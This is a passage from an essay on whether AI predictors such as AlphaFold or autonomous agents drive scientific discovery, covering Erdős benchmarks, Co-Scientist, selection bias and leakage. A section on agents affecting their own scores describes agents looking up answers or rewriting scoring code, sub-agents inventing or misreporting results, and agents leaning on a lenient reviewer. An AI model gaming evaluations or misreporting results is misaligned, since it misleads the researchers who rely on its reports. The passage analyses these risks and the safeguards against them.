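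People had a small part in the work. They set the questions and budgets, fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. The result describes agents in mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since stronger models have appeared.

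### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis has suggested a much harder test of whether AI can do original science. Researchers would give a system only what physicists knew in about 1901 and see whether it arrives at relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1905.

A model trained in 1901 to reduce its prediction error would have gained little accuracy by replacing Newton's laws with special relativity. Special relativity changes Newton's predictions by an amount that depends on γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so γ exceeds 1 by only five parts in a billion. On nearly every measurement available in 1901, Newton's laws would have been as accurate as Einstein's.

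Experiments on light and on very fast electrons did offer clues, but these could mislead. In 1905 and 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of electrons that seemed to contradict Einstein's theory and support a rival. Later experiments favoured Einstein's theory, so a system that dropped whichever theory fit Kaufmann's data worse would have dropped the right one.

Einstein also changed the form of the problem. A model that takes a time and returns a planet's position is built on the assumption that everyone shares the same time, and under relativity they do not. Ross King, who builds robots that do science, thinks this kind of step is beyond current methods. The question of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify already arose with early discovery programs, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that it "remains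 unresolved". His own robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried them out and revised its conclusions. By his account, it was the first machine to discover something new in this way, but people had given it the logical language in which it stated its hypotheses.

The relativity test would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1901 than today's language models train on, so a failure might only show a lack of data. A success could come from a hint, because the people choosing the texts and writing the instructions would know the answer. Hendrik Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics, so a system might reproduce the equations without Einstein's new view of time.

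### Co-Scientist and antibiotic resistance

A finished but unpublished discovery makes a more practical test. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the agent returned five explanations within two days. Its first choice was the one his team had reached, that tails acquired from viruses give access to new host species.

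The match is impressive, but Co-Scientist had a lot of human help. Penadés chose the problem and knew which facts mattered when he described it. His group had published a paper in 2023 showing that the genetic elements involved take tails from viruses, so part of the answer was already in print. His team also did the laboratory work that showed the explanation was right. Google DeepMind writes that the idea would have saved the team years, which is plausible, but they would still have had to test it along with the other four.

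In another case nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. When his laboratory tested them on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz, because it would have had both effective drugs 30 per cent of the time if they had been spread among the five at random. It is better evidence that an agent can suggest something worth testing.

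### The case for agents over AlphaFold

In their August 2026 *MIT Technology Review* essay, *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data*, Eric Schmidt and Suhas Mahesh use the antibiotic example to argue that agents are a better model for science than AlphaFold. Schmidt is a former head of Google and co-founded Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation where Mahesh leads work on AI for science.

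They agree with Listgarten that the conditions behind AlphaFold are rare, and expect other fields to take decades to meet them. This is partly because of money and partly because results are hard to repeat. Protein crystallography gives unusually repeatable results, but in most experimental science cell lines drift, chemicals contain impurities, and even laboratory humidity can change a measurement. A large dataset of such results might be too inconsistent to train a good model. They count weather forecasting, much of genomics and small areas of chemistry as exceptions.

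Schmidt and Mahesh point out that scientists already work without perfect data. A biologist looking for a drug target combines rough calculations, known structures and a few laboratory tests, weighing each according to how it tends to fail. An agent can do the same without a large dataset for each problem, because it runs on a general language model and can use many tools.

This is a good account of why agents can start work where a narrow predictor can't, but the essay's only evidence that they do the work well is the Co-Scientist result. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents lacked skill in weighing doubtful evidence. Schmidt and Mahesh acknowledge that agents have inconsistent judgement and invent facts. They say these barriers "will fall away" but don't explain how.

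They also expect speed to be the greatest benefit, because people stop debating an idea when testing it is faster. Testing is that fast in a computer simulation, but Peltz needed living cells for the test.

The contrast between agents and AlphaFold can be overstated, since an agent can use AlphaFold as a tool. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (2026), Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, predicts that discoveries in biology will come from pattern recognition on huge amounts of new data, with agents running automated laboratories to produce more. If he is right, agents will help most by producing the data that predictors need.

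### Ideas that outrun the laboratory

Google DeepMind calls agents "conjecture machines" because they produce ideas easily, while testing those ideas remains slow and expensive. An agent can propose a gene that might reverse ageing in cells, but it can't establish whether the gene does. Automated laboratories may help in some fields, though cells still need time to grow.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports a survey of 637 researchers in Britain and the United States by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week on average, and nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These figures are self-reported, and Google, which helped run the survey, sells AI.

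The number of discoveries a laboratory makes is roughly the number of ideas it tests times the share that are right. If it can run ten tests a year and 5 per cent succeed, it makes one discovery every two years. An agent that raises the number of ideas from twenty to a thousand doesn't increase the number of discoveries unless the ten ideas the laboratory tests are better. If the agent ranks the ideas well enough to raise the success rate to 20 per cent, the laboratory makes two discoveries a year. Ranking ideas well therefore matters more than generating more of them, but it is hard to train an agent to do this when each result takes months.

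### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has no such backlog when agents write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, used Lean to build a benchmark from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of these problems, picked 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026 and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

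Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no human help or internet access, but they had an offline library of mathematics papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

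By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

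People still selected what to publish and edited at least one of the papers. If each family answers about one problem, OpenAI thought the model's work was worth publishing for about 9 per cent of the problems. The company has not published the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

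Many of these results also have not been checked by computer. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

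Writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the original only cited.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or interesting either. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

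The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to apply exact calculations to problems in other sciences. In three months this produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. The results were often correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one result would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz published his account on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he had no obvious reason to understate Claude's abilities.

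### Disputes over credit

Even when a proof has been checked, it can be hard to tell how much of the research an agent did. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents worked under the direction of mathematicians, and Lean has checked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine. But the proof used an approach developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Scientific American reports. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress and adopted his method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about where the proof had come from.

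That month Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said the company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Outsiders would need to know what people had contributed, such as the question, unpublished data or laboratory work, to judge what Claude could find alone.

### Do agents also need fast checks?

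The strongest results so far come from mathematics and code. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that a computer can check a proof or program at almost no cost as soon as an agent produces it, so the agent can try many. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information.

Fast checks help during training, because developers can reward a model each time its proof or program passes. They also help once the model is in use. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent and 300 attempts, this probability is about 95 per cent, and a perfect checker can identify any correct answer.

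Now suppose the checker passes every correct answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. About three of the 300 attempts are correct, and about 15 wrong ones pass with them. Only about 17 per cent of the answers that pass are therefore correct, for the same reason that most alarms in breast screening are false. If each answer that passes then needs a year of laboratory work, the extra attempts mainly add to the backlog of answers waiting to be tested.

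AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, writes programs, scores them automatically and develops new versions from the best. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) reports that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. In materials science, by contrast, its best candidates are only leads, because someone still has to make and measure them.

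Kirgis and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks. In their earlier work, a comparable agent had built and released a phone app by itself. Agents had also become much better at reproducing published research, where the right answer is already known.

A fast check doesn't guarantee success. Astra had a reliable checker for all 68 Erdős problems and still failed on 63. Its attempts also weren't like independent draws. It solved one problem in all six attempts but failed every time on most of the others, so more attempts help only on problems a model is able to solve.

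The record may also make fast checks look more important than they are, because an agent's correct proof can count as a success the same day, while a correct idea about a disease may take years to confirm. Some ideas now in researchers' backlogs could turn out to be right. Mathematics also differs from biology in that it needs no laboratory and much of what mathematicians know is written down.

The evidence mostly suggests that agents, like predictors, do best where people agree on what counts as a good answer and can check it quickly. Agents depend much less on the other features. Co-Scientist, for example, worked from a written description of a problem, without a fixed format or its own archive of solved examples. Stability is harder to judge because none of these studies tested it.

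The accepted score and the short delay in development therefore seem to mark where machine learning works well in general, so they don't separate problems that suit predictors from problems that need agents. A field that lacks both is difficult for today's agents as well as for AlphaFold's methods. The settled format and the store of examples do help explain why a narrow predictor was enough for protein structure, because they let people specify the whole task before training began.

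AI reviewers might one day score open-ended work quickly. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, which matched the experts' judgement. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one.

### When an agent can affect its own score

An agent with access to a computer might also raise its score without doing the work, by looking up the answers during the test or rewriting the program that calculates the score. A predictor can overfit, but it can't do either of these, because it controls only its outputs f(x_i) when developers test it on (1/n) Σ d(f(x_i), y_i), where y_i are the correct answers and d measures the error.

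An agent can also follow the rules as written and still not do what the scientists wanted. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, writes that agents tend to find solutions that break scientists' unstated assumptions. If a chemist asks for the molecule that binds most tightly to a protein in a simulation, the agent might return one that exploits an error in the simulation, or one that nobody could make.

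Epoch AI guarded against this in its Erdős benchmark. The agent worked in one isolated part of the computer, and a separate program checked the proof in another. That program confirmed that the agent had proved exactly the original statement, using only permitted assumptions. But AI had translated some of the problems into Lean, and if a translation was wrong, an agent could still pass every check without solving the real problem. Bloom therefore reviewed those statements himself.

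Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating in their agents' records and found no significant case. The agents usually gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Five times, a copy doing work delegated by the main agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time. But both main agents gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer, and cited its favourable verdict on early drafts in their final reports.

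## Is it selection bias to cite these three cases?

Anyone who cites AlphaFold as evidence that science can do without autonomous AI draws a conclusion about unsolved problems from a solved one. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on how similar the problems are, which philosophers discuss as the reference class problem. It suffers from selection bias if people wouldn't have mentioned AlphaFold had it failed.

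Few advocates present the three cases as representative of science, so the charge of selection bias applies only when advocates use past successes to predict what AI can do in other fields.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of cases someone uses to predict how a new case will turn out. To estimate the chance that a predictor will soon be enough for RNA structure, one could ask how often predictors have succeeded on similar problems. But RNA structure belongs to many classes. Like protein structure, it is a problem of working out a molecule's shape from its sequence, which suggests a good chance, but it also has fewer than 2,000 measured examples, which suggests a poor one.

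The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrowing a class soon leaves too few cases to produce them. For example, the class of sequence-to-shape problems with a blind contest and fewer than 2,000 examples may contain only RNA structure.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, because they still have to decide which facts about a case to take into account. Philosophers had often thought it affected only people who define probability as how often something happens within a class. In Hájek's view, a probability is always conditional on something, so "the chance that a predictor will succeed" is incomplete until someone adds a description such as "given that the problem has a large archive".

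### Selecting cases by their outcome

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) tested a popular explanation in political science of why some developing countries had grown so fast. Researchers had usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, so many researchers concluded that controlling labour helped an economy grow.

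Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Across the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries, repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth (r² = 0.07), and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, which a study of only the fast-growing countries could not have shown.

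Choosing countries by region caused the same problem less obviously. East Asian economies had grown by 5.2 per cent a year on average, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing East Asia meant choosing fast-growing economies. The r² of 0.56 among East Asian countries alone is therefore weaker support for the theory than it seems. Similarly, someone who studies AI only in fields with large archives and public contests will see an unusually high success rate, even if they include every failure in those fields.

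Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, because a more careful analysis might still find an effect. Selection bias weakens the evidence for a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

The comparison also depends on which outcome matters. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that debates about selection bias sometimes stall over this kind of disagreement. For AlphaFold, the outcome could be that the model was accurate, that science gained a lot, or that science gained as much as it would have from an agent. AlphaFold's success establishes the first and supports the second. It can't establish the third, because that requires a comparison with agents, and all three usual cases are prediction-only systems.

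### An example with 1,000 problems

Suppose science consists of 1,000 problems, and 50 of them have the features that helped AlphaFold, such as a large archive and an accepted score. Predictors succeed on 80 per cent of those 50 and on 2 per cent of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Predictor succeeds | Predictor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the features | 40 | 10 | 50 |
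| Lacks the features | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 successes, 40 (68 per cent) have the features. Someone who saw only the successes might think that most scientific problems have these features, when only 5 per cent do. Three successes chosen at random would all have them about 30 per cent of the time, so finding three such cases would not be surprising.

The overall success rate is 5.9 per cent, and predictors fail far more often without the features than with them. Both findings depend on counting the 941 failures as well as the successes.

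The reference class problem also applies here, because the chance of success on a new problem depends on which class we put it in. The chance is 5.9 per cent if we know only that the problem belongs to science, 80 per cent if we learn that it has the features, and 2 per cent if we learn that it lacks them. Advocates who extend AlphaFold's success to all of science are using something like the 80 per cent figure when they should use the 5.9 per cent figure.

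The result depends heavily on how common the features are. If 300 problems had them instead of 50, predictors would succeed on about 25 per cent of all problems. About 62 per cent of problems would need the features for predictors to succeed on more than half. Nobody has measured the real share, though Listgarten, and Schmidt and Mahesh, think, in their judgement as researchers, that the conditions behind AlphaFold are rare.

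### Three successes drawn at random, or picked

How someone finds three successes can matter more than the successes themselves. One theory might be that predictors succeed on 60 per cent of scientific problems, and another that they succeed on 1 per cent.

If we draw three problems at random, the probability that predictors succeed on all three is 0.6³ = 0.216 under the first theory and 0.01³ = 0.000001 under the second. That result is 216,000 times as likely under the first theory, so someone who first thought the theories equally likely should, after seeing it, be almost certain that the second is wrong.

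Now suppose an advocate looks through 1,000 problems and picks three on which predictors succeeded. There would be about 600 successes under the first theory and about ten under the second. The chance of finding at least three is practically 100 per cent under the first theory and 99.7 per cent under the second. The three successes therefore hardly favour either theory, and someone who gave the first theory a 50 per cent chance should raise that to only about 50.1 per cent.

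The more problems people have tried, the more picking out the successes weakens the evidence. If they had tried only ten, at least three successes would be about 8,700 times as likely under the first theory, so even hand-picked cases would be good evidence. If they had tried 1,000, the three cases would be almost worthless as evidence.

The number of attempts is large. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identifies 310,957 papers since 1980 that applied AI in the natural sciences. The researchers found them by using a language model to classify titles and abstracts. Many of these papers address the same problems, and few aimed at anything as ambitious as AlphaFold. Still, if only one in 100,000 had led to a success on that scale, there would be about three to cite.

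### Which problems researchers try

Developers also choose problems before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Hassabis looks for problems with enough data and a clear objective, and DeepMind chose protein structure because it looked suitable. AlphaFold then went through a second round of selection when advocates chose it as an example because it had worked.

Hao and colleagues found signs of the first kind of selection across science. They used a text model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and measured how far each group extended from its centre. Over 1,000 repetitions per field, the AI papers extended 4.63 per cent less far, which suggests a narrower range of topics. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six disciplines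 studied and in more than 70 per cent of the 200-plus subfields.

AI use was also more common in topics with plenty of data. The correlation was 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. A topic's earlier citations and its funding priority had almost no correlation with AI use.

This measure of data is crude. Hao and colleagues counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in the titles and abstracts of papers on each topic. Papers that use AI probably mention data more often than others, so part of the correlation may be circular. Even if the measure were perfect, a correlation of 0.43 would account for only about 18 per cent of the variation between topics. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

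If researchers do prefer data-rich problems, the success rate they see will be too high. If they try all 50 of the 1,000 problems that have the features, but only 95 of the other 950, they get 40 successes from the first group and about two from the second. That is 42 successes from 145 attempts, or 29 per cent, about five times the rate if they tried all 1,000. About 95 per cent of the successes now have the features, up from 68 per cent, although the features are no more useful than before. Data-poor problems could therefore have few successes partly because researchers have tried fewer of them.

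Researchers have personal reasons to use AI as well. In Hao and colleagues' data, scientists who use AI receive 4.84 times as many citations a year as those who don't. Much of that gap may come from selection, because successful scientists may be more likely to take up AI. Among scientists with similar citation counts in their first three years, those who then adopted AI were receiving only 24 per cent more citations a year by their tenth year. Even this smaller gap is an incentive to look for problems that suit AI. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that such pressures could produce "scientific monocultures", in which a few methods and questions crowd out the others.

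### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Even when researchers try a hard problem, the published record may not show how badly the attempt went. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used AI to solve the equations for fluids and related systems. Engineers already have standard programs, called solvers, for these equations, so the main appeal of AI is speed. Of the 82 papers the review found that compared AI with a solver, 76 claimed that AI did better.

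They judged that 60 of those 76 papers, or 79 per cent, had used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough AI answer with a very precise answer from a solver. This is unfair because a solver can also give a rough answer much faster, usually by computing values at fewer points. Others used a solver far slower than the best available.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers, using stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the AI model in seven. One widely cited model had seemed up to 1,000 times as fast as a solver on a grid of 64 by 64 points. It was seven times as fast as a more efficient method on a 7 by 7 grid. Another model with a claimed speed-up of 1,000 times was ten times slower than a good solver.

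Abstracts also rarely mentioned negative results. In a random sample of papers on AI and equations of this kind, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. Experts know that physics-informed neural networks are slower than standard solvers for this task. Of 60 papers on these networks, only 8 per cent mentioned speed or computational demands relative to a standard solver in the abstract, compared with 80 per cent of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage.

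McGreivy describes how this happens in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. As a doctoral student in plasma physics, he tried physics-informed networks, couldn't get them to work on slightly harder equations, and presented the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference. He says it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how the method fails. He also thinks researchers often start with AI and then look for a problem that suits it, which can lead them to problems other methods have already solved.

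McGreivy's essay is one person's account, and his review with Hakim covers only the kinds of equation they know well. The review leaves out weather, but McGreivy accepts both weather forecasting and protein folding as real advances, and both fields have strong baselines.

Fluid simulation seems to have nearly all the features that helped AlphaFold. The input and output are settled, a solver can produce as many examples as anyone wants, the equations don't change, and a computer can measure the error immediately. But predictors improved on existing solvers much less than the papers claimed, because those solvers were already good. McGreivy and Hakim write that a good challenge for AI should be unsolved, or extremely tedious to solve by standard methods. Protein structure met that condition in 2018, when the alternative was months or years of laboratory work. In the example with 1,000 problems,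 much of fluid simulation would be among the ten that have the features but where predictors fail.

Weather is also a fluid problem, but weather models learn from reconstructions that include real observations, so they can be more accurate than a physics forecast. A model trained only on a solver's output usually can't be more accurate than the solver, though it can run faster.

### Leakage

A model can also appear to succeed because of data leakage, a misleading link between the inputs and the answers that comes from the way researchers collected or processed the data. The link won't be there when someone uses the model on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, group the errors into three broad types:

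- The model learns something from the test cases during training, for example because the same record appears in both sets.
- One of the inputs gives the answer away. In one study, a model "predicted" high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.
- The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. The pneumonia network that did worse in other hospitals is one of their examples.

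Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 the running list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show what share of all papers have the problem, because the reviews are not a representative sample. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

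They also examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex AI models seemed far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Every paper in their review that claimed such an advantage had leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

Contests such as CASP, where entrants can't see the answers, protect well against the first type of error. Most researchers who build a model for their own study can see the whole dataset. AlphaFold's success is therefore more trustworthy than a typical published success, which is a reason not to treat it as typical.

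According to *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, two papers in *Nature* in late 2023 claimed that AI had discovered over 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of them. Critics soon replied that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known, and that a sample of 250 compounds from the larger set was mostly junk. An advocate writing that December could reasonably have listed materials discovery as a success next to protein folding. Later lists tend to leave it out, so the remaining examples make AI's record look more reliable than it was.

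### Defences of the three cases

Selection bias doesn't weaken the claim that some great gains don't need autonomous AI, because AlphaFold supports that claim however many failures were left out. The bias matters only if an advocate claims that most or all great gains can be made without autonomous AI.

A second defence is that predicting protein structure was unusually hard. Researchers had struggled with it for decades, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy surprised even experts. If AI can succeed on a problem that hard, it seems it should succeed on easier ones.

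Protein structure was hard for people and for older methods, but it had the features that suit a predictor. A broad theory might give predictors a 60 per cent chance on any problem, while a narrower one might give them 80 per cent on problems with those features and 2 per cent on the rest. AlphaFold's success is slightly more likely under the narrower theory, so it doesn't support the broad one. Success on a problem without the features would be much better evidence for the broad theory, because it would be 30 times as likely under that theory as under the narrower one.

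The defence still has some merit. In 2017 nobody knew that the figure for problems with the features might be as high as 80 per cent. AlphaFold showed that, under the right conditions, a predictor could do much better than most experts expected, and it did so in a test whose rules and answers its developers did not control.

Advocates can also answer that benefits matter more than the number of problems solved. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 problems are worth one unit each and the other is worth 1,000. If that one is among the 59 that predictors solve, they deliver 1,058 of the 1,999 units, or 53 per cent of the total value, by solving only 5.9 per cent of the problems. Predictors could therefore provide most of the scientific benefit even though they don't solve most scientific problems.

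The same arithmetic can favour agents, because the most valuable problem may be one that predictors can't solve. Barnett's prediction that general agents will do far more for health than AlphaFold is a version of this argument. Estimates of value are also subject to selection bias. People know how much AlphaFold has contributed because it worked, but can only guess what a solution to ageing or a good model of the cell would be worth.

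### Do advocates of agents select too?

Advocates of agents can also be accused of selection bias. Schmidt and Mahesh rest much of their case on Co-Scientist's success with antibiotic resistance. To judge how much that result proves, we would need to know how many other unpublished discoveries people tested the agent on and how often it missed.

Mathematics has better records. Epoch AI chose its unsolved Erdős problems before testing and reported both failures and successes, so its results are not selected by outcome. OpenAI also disclosed roughly how many problems it had given its unreleased model, though it chose the problems itself.

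However, agents do best where answers are quick to check, so citing mathematics and code as evidence about the rest of science resembles Geddes's example of choosing East Asia. A fair count of agents' successes in mathematics is reliable evidence about mathematics but weak evidence of how often they would succeed in biology.

Sceptics can select as well, for instance by citing only the two poor research papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues.

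The fairest comparison would draw problems at random from a list made in advance, give each one to both a predictor and an agent, and publish every result. Nobody has done this on a large scale. As a step towards it, McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals agree to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. This would get more failures published, but it wouldn't stop researchers from choosing problems that suit their methods. McGreivy and Hakim also suggest that funders pay for more contests like CASP, but this has a similar limit, because a contest needs a problem whose answers someone can check.

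### The right class for a Scientist AI

Like AlphaFold, the general Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would have no goals of its own and would leave the experiments to people. But AlphaFold seems to have succeeded because it answers one kind of question, for which it had a large archive, whereas a Scientist AI would have to work on questions that have no archive.

General language models are closer in breadth, though broad training seems to have helped with protein design but not with predicting the effects of genetic changes. Co-Scientist's work is closer still, because it proposes hypotheses for people to test. But its developers call it an agent, so its successes would be poor evidence that science can do without agents. They could still show that an AI can produce useful hypotheses while people control the experiments, which is part of what Bengio and colleagues need.

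These classes support different forecasts, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which one to use. The narrowest suitable class is general systems that form and weigh theories without pursuing goals, but no such system has been finished, so there are no results to count. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a paper on statistical prediction, argues that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once. A funder that estimated the chances of 1,000 projects could check whether about a fifth of those rated at 20 per cent succeeded, and adjust its classes if they didn't. A Scientist AI is an individual case, and the paper accepts that purely statistical tools can't settle those.

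The record of narrow predictors therefore gives no usable estimate of how likely a Scientist AI is to succeed. Better evidence would come from building small versions, choosing questions beforehand that have no data archive, and testing the versions on them.
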